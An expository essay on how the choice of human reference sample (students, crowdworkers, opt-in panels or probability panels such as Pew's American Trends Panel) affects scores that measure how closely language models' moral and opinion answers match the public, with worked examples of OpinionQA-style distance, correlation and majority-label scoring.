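Researchers have often defended the use of crowdworkers by comparing them with students, and this defence is partly convincing. Sears argued in 1986 that students tend to have less settled attitudes than older adults and to comply more readily with authority. Both tendencies could distort a study of moral judgment. Student samples that Berinsky and colleagues used for comparison had an average age of 20, whereas crowdworkers include parents, people with jobs and people who never attended college. Berinsky and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk samples "will always be more diverse than student samples".

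The argument is roughly that crowdworkers are good enough because they are more diverse than students, and journals accept studies of students. This follows only if students were good enough for the claim in question, which the argument does not establish. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who leads the Cultural Cognition Project, objected in 2015 that validity is a threshold. He argued that if student samples are invalid for some kind of research, journals should reject those studies too, instead of using them to excuse another invalid sample.

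Crowdworkers were closer in age to US adults than students were, but still much younger. The average student was about 26 years younger than the average US adult, and the average crowdworker in 2010 was about 14 years younger. Samples of local adults from Ann Arbor and Princeton, with average ages of 43 and 45, came much closer. On some traits, such as gender, crowdworkers were no closer to the population than students were. Women made up 60% of the workers, 57% of the students and 52% of US adults, although the difference between workers and students is small enough to be chance.

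A diverse sample can still differ from the general population, because its average depends on the proportion of each kind of person in it. Suppose that 85% of students, 75% of crowdworkers and 60% of US adults think it acceptable to break a promise to a dying relative. Replacing the students with crowdworkers would cut the error from 25 percentage points to 15, so most of the error would remain.

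Crowdworkers may not fall between students and the public, although this example assumes they do. Kahan cites a 2014 study by Krupnikov and Levine in which Mechanical Turk workers and students responded differently to questions that test whether people's reactions match their stated political outlook. If the two pools are unusual in different ways, a crowdworker sample could be closer to the public than a student sample on one question and further away on another.

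Berinsky and colleagues ranked crowdworkers below internet panels and national probability samples and recommended them mainly for experiments, without claiming that they represent the public. In *How Representative Are Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers?* (2012), Richey and Taylor reported on 565 workers they had surveyed on the day of that year's presidential election. Berinsky's team replied that one can tell little from a sample's composition alone about whether its experimental results will hold elsewhere. Kahan objects to Mechanical Turk but holds a similar view of what makes a sample valid. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he accepted student samples for studying processes that work the same way in everyone.

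Showing that crowdworkers represent the population better than students do is useful less often than it seems for comparisons with language models. If nearly everyone condemns an act, such as torturing an animal for fun, students would be an adequate reference, and crowdworkers' greater diversity is helpful but not necessary. A researcher who wants to know whether a model accepts euthanasia about as often as US adults do needs evidence that crowdworkers are close to US adults on euthanasia, not just that they differ from students. Such evidence exists for some subjects. For example, Mechanical Turk workers' answers about their experiences and knowledge of online privacy and security were closer to the US population's than those of a web panel matched to the census. Their answers were a good guide to those of people under 50 or with some college education, but less so to those of older people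 who had never attended college.

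## How a skewed sample changes a model's agreement score

A skewed sample can raise a model's agreement score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model's answers and how the researcher calculates the score. Three common calculations are the distance between the model's and the sample's answer percentages, the correlation between those percentages, and the share of items on which the model picks the majority's answer.

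### The OpinionQA method

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) works out a distance score in detail. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew Research Center ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Each survey had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Many questions have little to do with morality. Science accounts for 160, while religion accounts for 12 and abortion for 4.

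For each question, the team used Pew's respondent weights to calculate what share of people chose each answer. They repeated the calculation for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

The team gave the model the same question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as its next word. They then excluded the option "Refused" and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. A model that gives 70% to option A and 30% to option B is then comparable to a group in which 70% of people choose A.

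The team compared the two sets of percentages using the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. Suppose a question has four answers in order, from "always wrong" to "never wrong". Of 100 people, 40 choose the first answer, 30 the second, 20 the third and 10 the fourth, while the model's probabilities are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Matching the people's answers to the model's takes at least 60 one-step moves, or 0.6 steps per person. With four answers, the maximum is three steps per person, so the distance is 0.6/3 = 0.2 of the maximum and the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.

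In general, the agreement score over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{WD_q}{N_q-1}\right),$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $N_q$ is the number of answer options for question $q$, leaving out refusal. A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question. A score of 0 means that all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other.

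Counting steps lets the score distinguish near misses from complete disagreement. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67 on a four-point scale, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. A measure that only counted mismatched answers would give both models the same low score. When the last option was something like "neither", the team placed it at the midpoint of the scale.

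### Distance

With two options, $N-1$ is 1 and the distance is the gap between two percentages. If 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives find an act acceptable, the acceptance rate is 60% in an evenly split population and 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68% in a pool that is 70% liberal. The table shows how four models would score.

| Model's rate of "acceptable" | Score against the population (60%) | Score against the pool (68%) | Change |
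|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.93 | +0.08 |
| 64% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

The skewed pool makes the two permissive models look closer to the population than they are, and the model at 50% look further away. It can also reverse a ranking. The model at 50% is closer to the population than the model at 75%, but a researcher with only the pool would report the opposite.

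Changing the reference sample can change a model's score by at most the distance between the two samples, which is eight points here. This limit also holds for questions with more than two options and for averages over many questions, because the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

On the four policy questions in the 2010 survey by Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, Mechanical Turk workers differed from national samples by about 11 percentage points on average. If each question is treated as a choice between support and no support, switching from one reference to the other could change a model's average score on these four questions by at most about 0.11.

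It is harder to guess whether a skewed sample will raise or lower a model's score. A model that always gives the liberal answer to those four questions would score about 0.62 against the national samples and 0.59 against the workers. Its score would be lower against the workers, even though they were more liberal than the country overall, because they gave less support than the national samples to three of the four liberal policies.

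If a model nearly always gives the same answer, its agreement score changes by the full size of the skew. For example, if it calls an act acceptable every time, its rate of 100% is above any sample's, so an eight-point skew changes its score on that item by eight points. A model whose answers are as mixed as people's is more likely to have a rate between those of the crowdworker and representative samples, in which case its score changes by less than the skew.

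The same skew can also change some models' scores more than others'. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives scores by age group on OpinionQA for models that stated a percentage for each answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 against people aged 18 to 29 and 92.1 against people aged 65 or over. The small open model OLMo-2-7B scored 68.9 against the younger group and 62.1 against the older one. A sample with too few older people would probably raise OLMo's score and barely change Claude's.

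### Correlation

A correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, so a constant skew leaves it unchanged. In the next example, the crowdworker pool and the model are both more permissive than the population on each of five items, the pool by eight points and the model by five.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correlation with the model | Average gap from the model |
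|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1 | 5 points |
| Pool | 18% | 38% | 58% | 78% | 98% | 1 | 3 points |
| Model | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | | |

The correlation is perfect with both samples, but the average gap differs. The model is more permissive than the population but stricter than the pool. A developer who had only the pool for comparison might conclude that the model was slightly too strict and make it more permissive, which would move it further from the population.

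A skew that varies between items does change the correlation, but not by much. Suppose the pool matched the population on four of the items and was 30 points more permissive on item 2, perhaps because that item concerns a religious offence. The pool would then rank items 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The same model's correlation with the pool would still be 0.91, which most readers would read as strong agreement.

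*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that the correlation of .95 Dillion and colleagues found between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's held across demographic groups, including people of different ages. How closely the model's ordering of items matches people's therefore doesn't seem to depend on who was in the sample, but the groups may still have differed in their average ratings.

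Later work found large differences between model and human ratings despite a high correlation. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 situations. Ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The correlation would also not have revealed a sample bias of a few tenths of a point.

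### Majority labels

Many benchmarks label each item with the majority's answer and report how often the model agrees with that label. A skewed sample can change this score only when it moves the share of raters who chose an answer across 50%, which flips the item's label.

More labels flip when more items are close to an even split. With 1,000 items spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a pool that was eight points too permissive would flip about 80 labels. This could change a model's accuracy by up to eight percentage points, or by almost nothing if the model called half of those 80 acts acceptable. With items spread evenly between 40% and 60%, as in a collection of hard dilemmas, the same skew would flip 40% of the labels. It would flip very few in a benchmark such as ETHICS, which kept only items on which annotators largely agreed.

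Even groups with quite different politics often have the same most common answer to ordinary survey questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only the OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion, so Democrats and Republicans seem to agree on the top answer to most of the 1,498 questions. Crowdworkers differ from the public less than the two parties differ from each other, so using them as the reference would presumably change the most common answer on even fewer questions. But labelling each question with its most common answer also exaggerates small differences. If 49% of one group and 51% of another choose "yes" on a yes-or-no question, the groups get opposite labels, although their distance score is 0.98.

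### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. These models are now several generations old, but the results still show what a comparison with a probability panel can reveal.

None of the nine models matched the US public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change.

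Models trained only on internet text were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the models trained only on text, so training on feedback does not always cause this shift. All nine models had low agreement scores with people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

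The team found that text-davinci-003, the newest of the OpenAI models, had low agreement partly because it typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, even on subjects that divide people. For instance, it approved of President Biden 99% of the time, while real Democrats were more divided. A comparison based only on each group's most common answer would have made it look highly representative of Democrats. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

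The groups that OpenAI's tuned models resembled were similar to the crowdworkers described in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that the workers' views carried over to the models, because OpenAI had not published the data used for its commercial systems or described the workers involved.

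If crowdworkers shaped a model's answers during training, a benchmark that also uses crowdworkers would compare the model with the same kind of people who trained it. A high agreement score would then partly measure how well the training had worked. Disagreement from older or more religious people would be missing from both the model's answers and the reference.

Liu and colleagues give some experimental support for the first step. They trained three small open models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on explicit answers to opinion questions, and varied the shares of answers that matched each of two groups' majority views. When the mix leaned towards one group, the models leaned further that way on the questions they had trained on. On other questions they shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, but not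 the lean. Commercial developers train much larger models on far more varied material, so the experiment shows that a skew can pass from training data to a model, but it doesn't measure how much of the skew passes in practice.

### Newer models and national surveys

Recent comparisons still find large gaps. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6-sol with the Korean public on eight policy questions from two national surveys, which had about 3,000 and 2,800 respondents. The team reduced each question to a choice between two positions. With no instructions about whom to imitate, the model differed from the public by an average of 41 percentage points, equivalent to an OpinionQA score of about 0.59.

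Telling the model it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap only to 39 points. Giving it the sex, age, education and region of 640 invented Koreans, one at a time, reduced the gap to 30. Five other models, given fuller profiles, had gaps of at least 23 points. The team found a similar mismatch when it compared invented Americans with Pew's figures.

Sampling error can't plausibly explain this gap. Even if the surveys were wrong by ten points on every question, the model would still be at least 31 points from the true figures. Much of the gap comes from the model's uniform answers. On six of the eight questions, GPT-6-sol took the same side at least 99% of the time, while the public never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. The team used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, which encourages uniformity. But with a setting that allowed more variety, the gap for the invented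 Koreans was still 31 points.

The same figures show that a small sampling error can change which side has the majority. GPT-6-sol, without a profile, agreed with the majority on four of the eight questions. If a skewed sample had put support for the first-listed position seven points lower on every question, the model would have agreed with the majority on six, while its average distance would have risen only from 41 points to 42. Five of the questions had majorities of 58% or less, so this shift would have been enough to reverse several of them.

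*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared ratings from 21 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people's ratings of 116 short scenes. Each scene shows someone breaking a moral or social rule, rated from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The models ranked the kinds of violation roughly as people did, but on average they judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

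Kirgis describes the human sample as nationally representative, but also as a single sample on Qualtrics, a company that usually supplies volunteers from opt-in panels. The sample's political make-up matters because liberals tend to care less than conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity. If the sample had too many liberals, its ratings on those subjects would be too lenient, and the models would differ from the US public by more than Kirgis found, or by less if it had too many conservatives. A skewed sample would affect the ranking of the scenes much less.

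Some studies with better results instead ask models to predict what other people think. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict which way a group's answers differ from the national figure. They scored 79% to 83% on 382 such differences, with half credit for predicting no difference. Models can also predict badly. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating at 60% to 80% or more during the 2024 campaign, when polls showed a nearly even split. Neither result is an agreement score in the sense used here, because a model could correctly predict that 40% of a country objects to euthanasia without ever objecting to it itself.

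### One set of models, two human samples

The direct test would score the same models on the same moral items against both a crowdworker sample and a probability sample. Searches have found no such study, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on a moral benchmark. The arithmetic above shows what could happen, and the known differences between crowdworkers and the public suggest shifts of several points on some items.

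The closest example is *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), which compared five models with two existing samples of 125 and 742 people. The people and the models all judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' ratings of the doctor's character correlated with the smaller sample's at 0.90 to 0.95 and with the larger sample's at 0.75 to 0.94. Across all the ratings, including those of the doctor's motives, every model typically differed from the human averages by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale, whichever sample was the reference.

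For these models, the choice of sample mattered less than the difference between models and people. The two samples differed by about a third of a point on how far the doctor acted from duty, while models and people differed by more than a point. But each correlation is calculated from only four averages, one for each thing the doctor did. Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of 0.92 with the smaller sample while giving almost the same rating to silence (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08).

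The comparison also can't isolate the effect of recruitment, because the smaller sample read the story as something that had just happened in their own team, while the larger sample read it as something they had heard about later. The samples also differed in age and share of students, and Wu and Dreher present neither as a random sample of a country's population.

A cleaner test could reuse existing moral questions. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tests models on 19 topics from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, and on eight from a 2013 Pew survey. The topics include divorce, euthanasia, bribery and gambling. A researcher could put the same questions, word for word, to crowdworkers in one of the surveyed countries and score each model against both sets of answers. The surveys would have to be recent, because views on subjects such as homosexuality can change a good deal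 in ten years, and a difference in scores caused by the survey's date would look just like one caused by the sample.

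## How accurate opt-in samples are when the true figure is known

Scoring a model against two human samples can show that the samples disagree, but not which is further from the truth. To measure accuracy, survey researchers ask questions for which the population figure is already known from official records or large government surveys, then compare each sample's result with that figure. The usual measure is the average absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error so that overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out.

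Pew Research Center illustrates the calculation with an invented survey about smoking. In it, 15% of respondents smoke every day, 8% smoke on some days, 19% no longer smoke and 55% have never smoked 100 cigarettes. The known values are 9%, 3%, 22% and 63%, so the survey misses by 6, 5, 3 and 8 points, an average of 5.5. For a question with $K$ answers, the formula is

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|s_k-t_k|,$$

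where $s_k$ is the survey's percentage for answer $k$ and $t_k$ is the known value. Researchers then average $E$ over all the questions.

### Pew's test of six samples

In the study that revealed the food-stamp error, Pew asked 29,937 US adults the same questions in June and July 2021, in six samples of about 5,000 each. Three samples came from probability panels, including Pew's American Trends Panel. The other three came from opt-in suppliers: a marketplace that draws on many panels, a company with a single panel, and a company that combined its own panel with several marketplaces. The questionnaire included 28 questions for which the true figure was known, on subjects such as work, benefits, housing, health and voting.

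The opt-in samples had demographic quotas, and Pew then weighted all six samples the way it weights its own panel, on party and religion as well as demographics. The errors it found therefore remained after both quotas and fairly elaborate weighting.

Pew Research Center found an average error of 5.8 points in the opt-in samples and 2.6 points in the probability panels. Even the best opt-in sample (5.0) was less accurate than the worst panel (3.0). With 5,000 people per sample, chance alone would produce an average error of less than one point. One of the panels was Pew's own, but the other two were about equally accurate.

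The table compares some of the known values with the average estimate from each kind of sample.

| Measure | Known value | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household received food stamps in 2020 | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| Received Social Security in 2020 | 22% | 26% | 37% |
| Worked at any time in 2020 | 64% | 63% | 53% |
| Never served in the military | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Married | 52% | 53% | 44% |
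| Voted in 2020, among eligible adults | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| Voted for Trump, among 2020 voters | 47% | 44% | 44% |

Each opt-in sample was off by more than five percentage points on 11 to 17 of the 28 questions, compared with two to five for each panel. The three opt-in samples came from different suppliers but usually erred in the same direction, so pooling their answers would have left most of the error.

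On a few questions the opt-in samples did as well as the panels or better. They were more accurate on COVID-19 vaccination, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.9 for the panels, and slightly more accurate on citizenship. They also came close to the true turnout, which the panels overestimated. On vote choice, both kinds of sample understated Trump's share by about three points. Their error averaged only 1.2 points across the five answers, but hardly anyone chose three of those answers.

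Opt-in errors were much larger for some groups than for others. On the 25 questions for which it had known values by group, Pew Research Center found an average opt-in error of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The panels' error was 3.6 points for both groups. For people aged 65 or over, the opt-in error was 2.6 points. Pew attributes much of the difference to people who answer "Yes" to almost everything and probably also misreport their age and ethnicity. An opt-in sample is therefore a particularly weak basis for judging how closely a model matches young or Hispanic Americans.

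The known values are approximate. At first, all six samples seemed to greatly overstate the share of adults with a retirement account. Pew Research Center then learned that the government survey it was using undercounted these accounts, and switched to another. Pew's figure for food allergies came from a 2010 survey, so part of the samples' apparent overestimate may be a real increase since then. Pew also cautions that different questions or weights might have changed how the samples compared. But it judged all six samples against the same figures, so mistakes in a few figures are unlikely to explain a twofold difference in error.

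### Other tests since 2004

Pew's result agrees with an earlier study, *Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2011). In 2004 and 2005, nine firms gave the same questionnaire to samples of roughly 1,000 to 1,800 adults. One firm surveyed randomly dialled telephone numbers, one surveyed a probability panel online, and seven ran opt-in internet surveys. The known values used to check the answers included the shares of adults with a passport and with a driver's licence. The two probability surveys were consistently more accurate, even after weighting. The accuracy of the opt-in surveys also varied more from question to question.

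MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, repeated the exercise with data from 2012 and a larger set of questions. Their figures are not directly comparable with Pew's because they used the root mean squared error, which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that large errors count for more. For example, errors of 0, 0, 10 and 10 points have a simple average of 5 but a root mean squared error of 7.1.

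On 30 measures that no firm had used for quotas or weighting, the probability panel had an error of 4.9 points, and the six opt-in samples had errors between 6.4 and 9.4. How a firm ranked for accuracy on basic demographic traits was almost unrelated to how it ranked on the other measures (correlation 0.10). That correlation is rough because there were so few firms, but it is a reason not to treat a close match on age and race as evidence that a sample's other answers are accurate.

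MacInnis and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in the telephone surveys between the two tests, although the response rate fell from 36% to 15%. This matters because critics of probability surveys often point to their low response rates. The opt-in surveys showed no significant improvement over the same period. MacInnis and colleagues advise reading their results as case studies, because they didn't choose the firms or the questions at random.

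Other comparisons have been more favorable to opt-in samples. Ansolabehere and Schaffner ran an opt-in internet survey alongside telephone and postal surveys in 2010 for *Re-Examining the Validity of Different Survey Modes for Measuring Public Opinion* (2011), and MacInnis and colleagues count them among the defenders of opt-in methods. Pew Research Center (2016) gave a 56-question survey, with 20 known values, to nine opt-in samples from eight suppliers and compared the results with its own panel. The sample from the polling company YouGov outperformed the other eight and Pew's panel. Pew has since changed how it recruits and weights its panel, partly in response to that study.

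The 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey, funded by the US National Science Foundation, interviewed 19,820 people around that year's congressional elections. It combined a probability panel, random addresses and random telephone numbers with two opt-in panels and two marketplaces. Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, checked its answers against three known values, and the results differed by subject:

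- House vote: Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote. The weighted estimate was 51.2% from the probability samples and 48.8% from the opt-in samples.
- Births: the opt-in samples came somewhat closer than the probability samples to the number of children born since 2012.
- Internet access: the opt-in samples understated the share of people with paid access at home and overstated the share with free access.

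When Enns and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 people from the data, the gap on the House vote was too small to distinguish from chance. Their results are good evidence that the better method can vary by subject. But Pew's comparison with 28 known values is stronger evidence about average accuracy than their comparison with three. Enns co-founded Verasight, which sells surveys from its own online panel.

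Opt-in polls have their best record in elections. Enns and Rothschild analysed 355 polls from the last two months of the 2020 presidential race and found that polls combining opt-in and probability sampling were the most accurate, followed by opt-in polls and then probability polls. Unlike researchers on moral judgment, election pollsters can select or weight respondents on traits that predict votes very well, such as party and past vote, and can correct their methods once they learn the true result of each election.

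### Why suppliers differ

Soon after Pew published the 2016 study, YouGov explained why its sample had done so well. YouGov has a commercial interest, since it sells surveys based on its own opt-in panel, but it described its methods in some detail. It selects people from a large panel so that the sample matches the population on many traits at once, including politics, rather than using quotas for a few demographic traits. It argued that samples matched only on basic demographics remain biased, whether or not the original recruitment was random. It also argued that probability panels are not true probability samples, because so few of the people they approach take part.

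Pew had raised a concern about matching samples on party and ideology, because surveys usually set out to measure them. For instance, a survey that forces its share of Democrats to match an old figure can't detect a change in that share. YouGov answered that it generally selects people by the party they reported at an earlier election, for which good figures exist, rather than by their current party.

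YouGov's success in 2016 supports its own method more than opt-in sampling in general. YouGov described most other suppliers as "doing little more than quota sampling" with some old-fashioned weighting. Prolific's representative sample is also a quota sample, so a researcher can't cite YouGov's result as evidence that Prolific's sample is accurate.

Verasight responded to Pew's later study by asking 4,047 members of its own panel 25 of the 28 questions in September 2023. Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2023), in *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, report that Verasight's answers, collected without quotas, were more accurate than those of all three opt-in samples in Pew's test. All four researchers worked for Verasight, and their paper also advertises the company's prices.

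Verasight's results are not directly comparable with Pew's, because Verasight compared answers from 2023 with the known values that Pew had used for 2021. Verasight also weighted on income, smoking and type of home, which Pew did not, and this probably improved its accuracy on related questions such as vaping and receipt of benefits. It recruits some of its panel through random addresses and random text messages, so its result is weaker evidence about panels made up entirely of volunteers.

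Verasight adds that its sample beat at least one of Pew's three probability panels on more than half of the answer categories. This is an easy standard to meet, because a sample exactly as accurate as the panels would beat at least one of them about three times in four.

Verasight also gives a margin of sampling error of 2.3 points. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted by Langer, calls such margins misleading for opt-in samples. The margin covers only chance error, which was a small part of the total error in Pew's test. A narrow confidence interval around crowdworkers' answers in a moral benchmark can mislead for the same reason.

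A supplier's past accuracy is only a partial guide to how accurate its next sample will be. Pew Research Center notes that the make-up of opt-in samples can vary from survey to survey even when the supplier and specifications stay the same.

### From facts to moral opinions

None of these known figures measures what people think is right or wrong. Referendums on abortion or the death penalty come closest, but they cover only people who voted, and only one particular law. Researchers therefore have to infer a sample's accuracy on moral questions from its accuracy on other subjects.

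Yeager and colleagues state that for an opt-in sample to be accurate, the factors that decide who ends up in it must be unrelated to the answers, or the organiser must fully adjust for them. Suppose that 60% of adults accept some act, and that those who accept it are one and a half times as likely to join the sample as those who don't. Acceptance in the sample will then be 0.6 × 1.5 / (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4), or 69%. If both groups were equally likely to join, the sample would give the right figure even if its members were unusual in other ways.

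One reason to expect errors on moral questions is that people's values are related to their circumstances, which opt-in samples can misstate. Pew's opt-in samples understated the share of married adults by eight points. If 40% of married adults and 60% of unmarried adults accepted some act, the sample would overstate acceptance by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points. An error about people's circumstances therefore produces a smaller error about their opinions, although several such errors can add up.

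Chang and Krosnick (2009) also provide some direct evidence about attitudes in *National Surveys via RDD Telephone Interviewing versus the Internet*. They gave the same political questionnaire to two probability samples and an opt-in sample. The opt-in respondents were unusually interested in politics and knew a lot about it, and their sample remained less representative than the probability samples after weighting. If people who join a survey panel have also thought more than most about moral controversies, their answers could differ from those of other people with the same background.

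Careless respondents can distort answers about values as easily as answers about food stamps. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that removing such respondents reduced error on most measures, but no method was a sure solution.

However, opt-in samples may be more accurate on moral questions than on the questions Pew checked against known values. Several of the largest errors Pew found concerned work and benefits, and people who are out of work or short of money have an obvious reason to take paid surveys. Their views on lying or loyalty may have much less to do with why they joined. Many of the worst errors also arose on yes-or-no questions about uncommon experiences, where a few false "Yes" answers can double the estimate. Moral benchmarks often use rating scales, where indiscriminate agreement would distort the results differently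 and perhaps less.

The accurate figures for vote choice are encouraging too, but Pew had weighted the samples on party, which probably predicts votes much better than it predicts answers to unfamiliar moral questions.

Researchers can check the opinions in an opt-in sample only against another survey. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) does this for nine sources with 13,053 respondents in total, using the 2020 American National Election Studies as the standard. The sources that used demographic quotas came closer to the standard, including on attitudes, so quotas seem to help with opinions as well as facts. However, respondents from those sources answered less carefully. The standard is itself a survey that people can decline, so a gap between it and an opt-in sample doesn't prove that the opt-in sample is wrong. The main reason to trust the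 standard more is that probability surveys have usually been more accurate where the truth is known.

It seems reasonable to assume that an opt-in sample with quotas is off by several points on contested moral questions, though nobody has measured this error. If the error were six points on every yes-or-no question, it could raise one model's distance score by 0.06 and lower another's by the same amount. A researcher could then be certain which of two models was closer to the public only if their scores differed by more than 0.12.

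### Prolific and Mechanical Turk

There is much less evidence on the two platforms that moral benchmarks use most. Prolific did not exist at the time of the 2004 and 2012 tests. Pew withheld the names of its suppliers in 2021, but its descriptions suggest they were commercial panels and marketplaces rather than crowdwork sites. The main opt-in suppliers for the Collaborative Midterm Survey were YouGov, Dynata, Paradigm and Ipsos, some of which also used partner companies.

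Studies of Mechanical Turk and Prolific have mostly compared their users with other survey samples. In 2010 data from Berinsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers differed from national samples by an average of about 11 points on four policy questions. That is nearly twice Pew's average opt-in error, but the two figures are not equivalent, because Berinsky and colleagues set no quotas, had no official figures for these questions, and asked about opinions rather than facts.

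Crowdworkers may answer more accurately than commercial panel members. Prolific checks identity documents, and Mechanical Turk requesters could reject poor work, which probably discouraged some careless or false answers. However, many moral studies on these platforms set no quotas, so their samples may resemble the population less than Pew's opt-in samples did. A crowdworker sample's error could therefore be larger or smaller than the 5.8 points Pew found.

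Researchers could measure the error on Prolific directly by adding some of Pew's published factual questions to a moral survey and comparing the answers with current official figures. It is too late to do this for Mechanical Turk. Large errors on these questions would cast doubt on the whole sample, but small errors would not guarantee accurate moral answers, because a sample can be accurate on one subject and inaccurate on another.

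## Errors in the probability panels used as the standard

Probability panels did better than opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 test, but still missed the known values by 2.6 points on average. A researcher who finds a gap of two or three points between a model and such a panel can't tell whether the model or the panel is off.

### From address list to published percentage

Evans and Corichi (2026) report in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* that 47% of US adults consider having an abortion morally wrong, 21% consider it acceptable and 31% say it is not a moral issue. The figures come from 3,605 American Trends Panel members who answered between March 24 and 30, 2025. Many more people could have been in the sample but dropped out. The table gives the share who remained at each stage for that survey and for a more recent one, described in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey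 methodology* (2026).

| Stage | March 2025 | August 2026 | Left from 1,000 people, at the August 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 11% | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 73% | 74% | 89 |
| Still active when the survey began | 35% | 40% | 36 |
| Answered the survey | 89% | 92% | 33 |
| Cumulative response rate | 3% | 3% | |

Most of the loss happens before Pew sends a survey. In 2026, response rates for individual surveys were 95% in April and 86% in June, but the cumulative rate was 3% both times. Pew causes some of the dropout itself. About once a year, it removes members who have missed several surveys in a row. It also retires some members of overrepresented groups, such as Democrats with college degrees, who tend to stay in the panel longer than others.

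After the March 2025 survey closed, Pew discarded three respondents for careless answering. It gave each of the others a starting weight based on their chance of recruitment, adjusted the weights until the sample matched the population on the traits Pew usually uses, and then capped the most extreme weights. The 47% is the weighted share, and its margin of error of 1.9 points accounts only for chance in sampling.

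### Random invitations and voluntary answers

People who receive Pew's letter can ignore it, and those who answer may hold different views from those who don't. If half of all adults accept some act, and 3.6% of those who accept it and 3.0% of those who don't answer the survey, it will estimate acceptance at 54.5%. If the response rates were 60.6% and 60.0%, the same difference of 0.6 points would produce an estimate of 50.2%. A low response rate therefore allows a large bias, but it doesn't create one by itself. If 3% of both groups answered, the estimate would be right apart from chance.

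People who vote and volunteer are more willing than others to join panels. That helps explain why the panels in Pew Research Center's 2021 test overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, even after Pew weighted them on volunteering and voter registration. Some respondents may have falsely claimed to have voted, but the membership is also skewed. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) found that between 76% and 82% of eligible panel members were registered to vote in 2018, depending on when they had joined, compared with the Census Bureau's estimate of 67% for adult citizens.

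Having too many voters in a sample distorts opinion estimates more when voters and nonvoters disagree more. *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the summer of 2020, 49% of voters and 38% of nonvoters wanted a smaller government. A sample with eight points too many voters would therefore overstate support for smaller government by 0.08 × 11, or about 0.9 points. The same excess would not affect the estimate of how many people think newcomers from other countries strengthen American society, because 61% of each group said they do.

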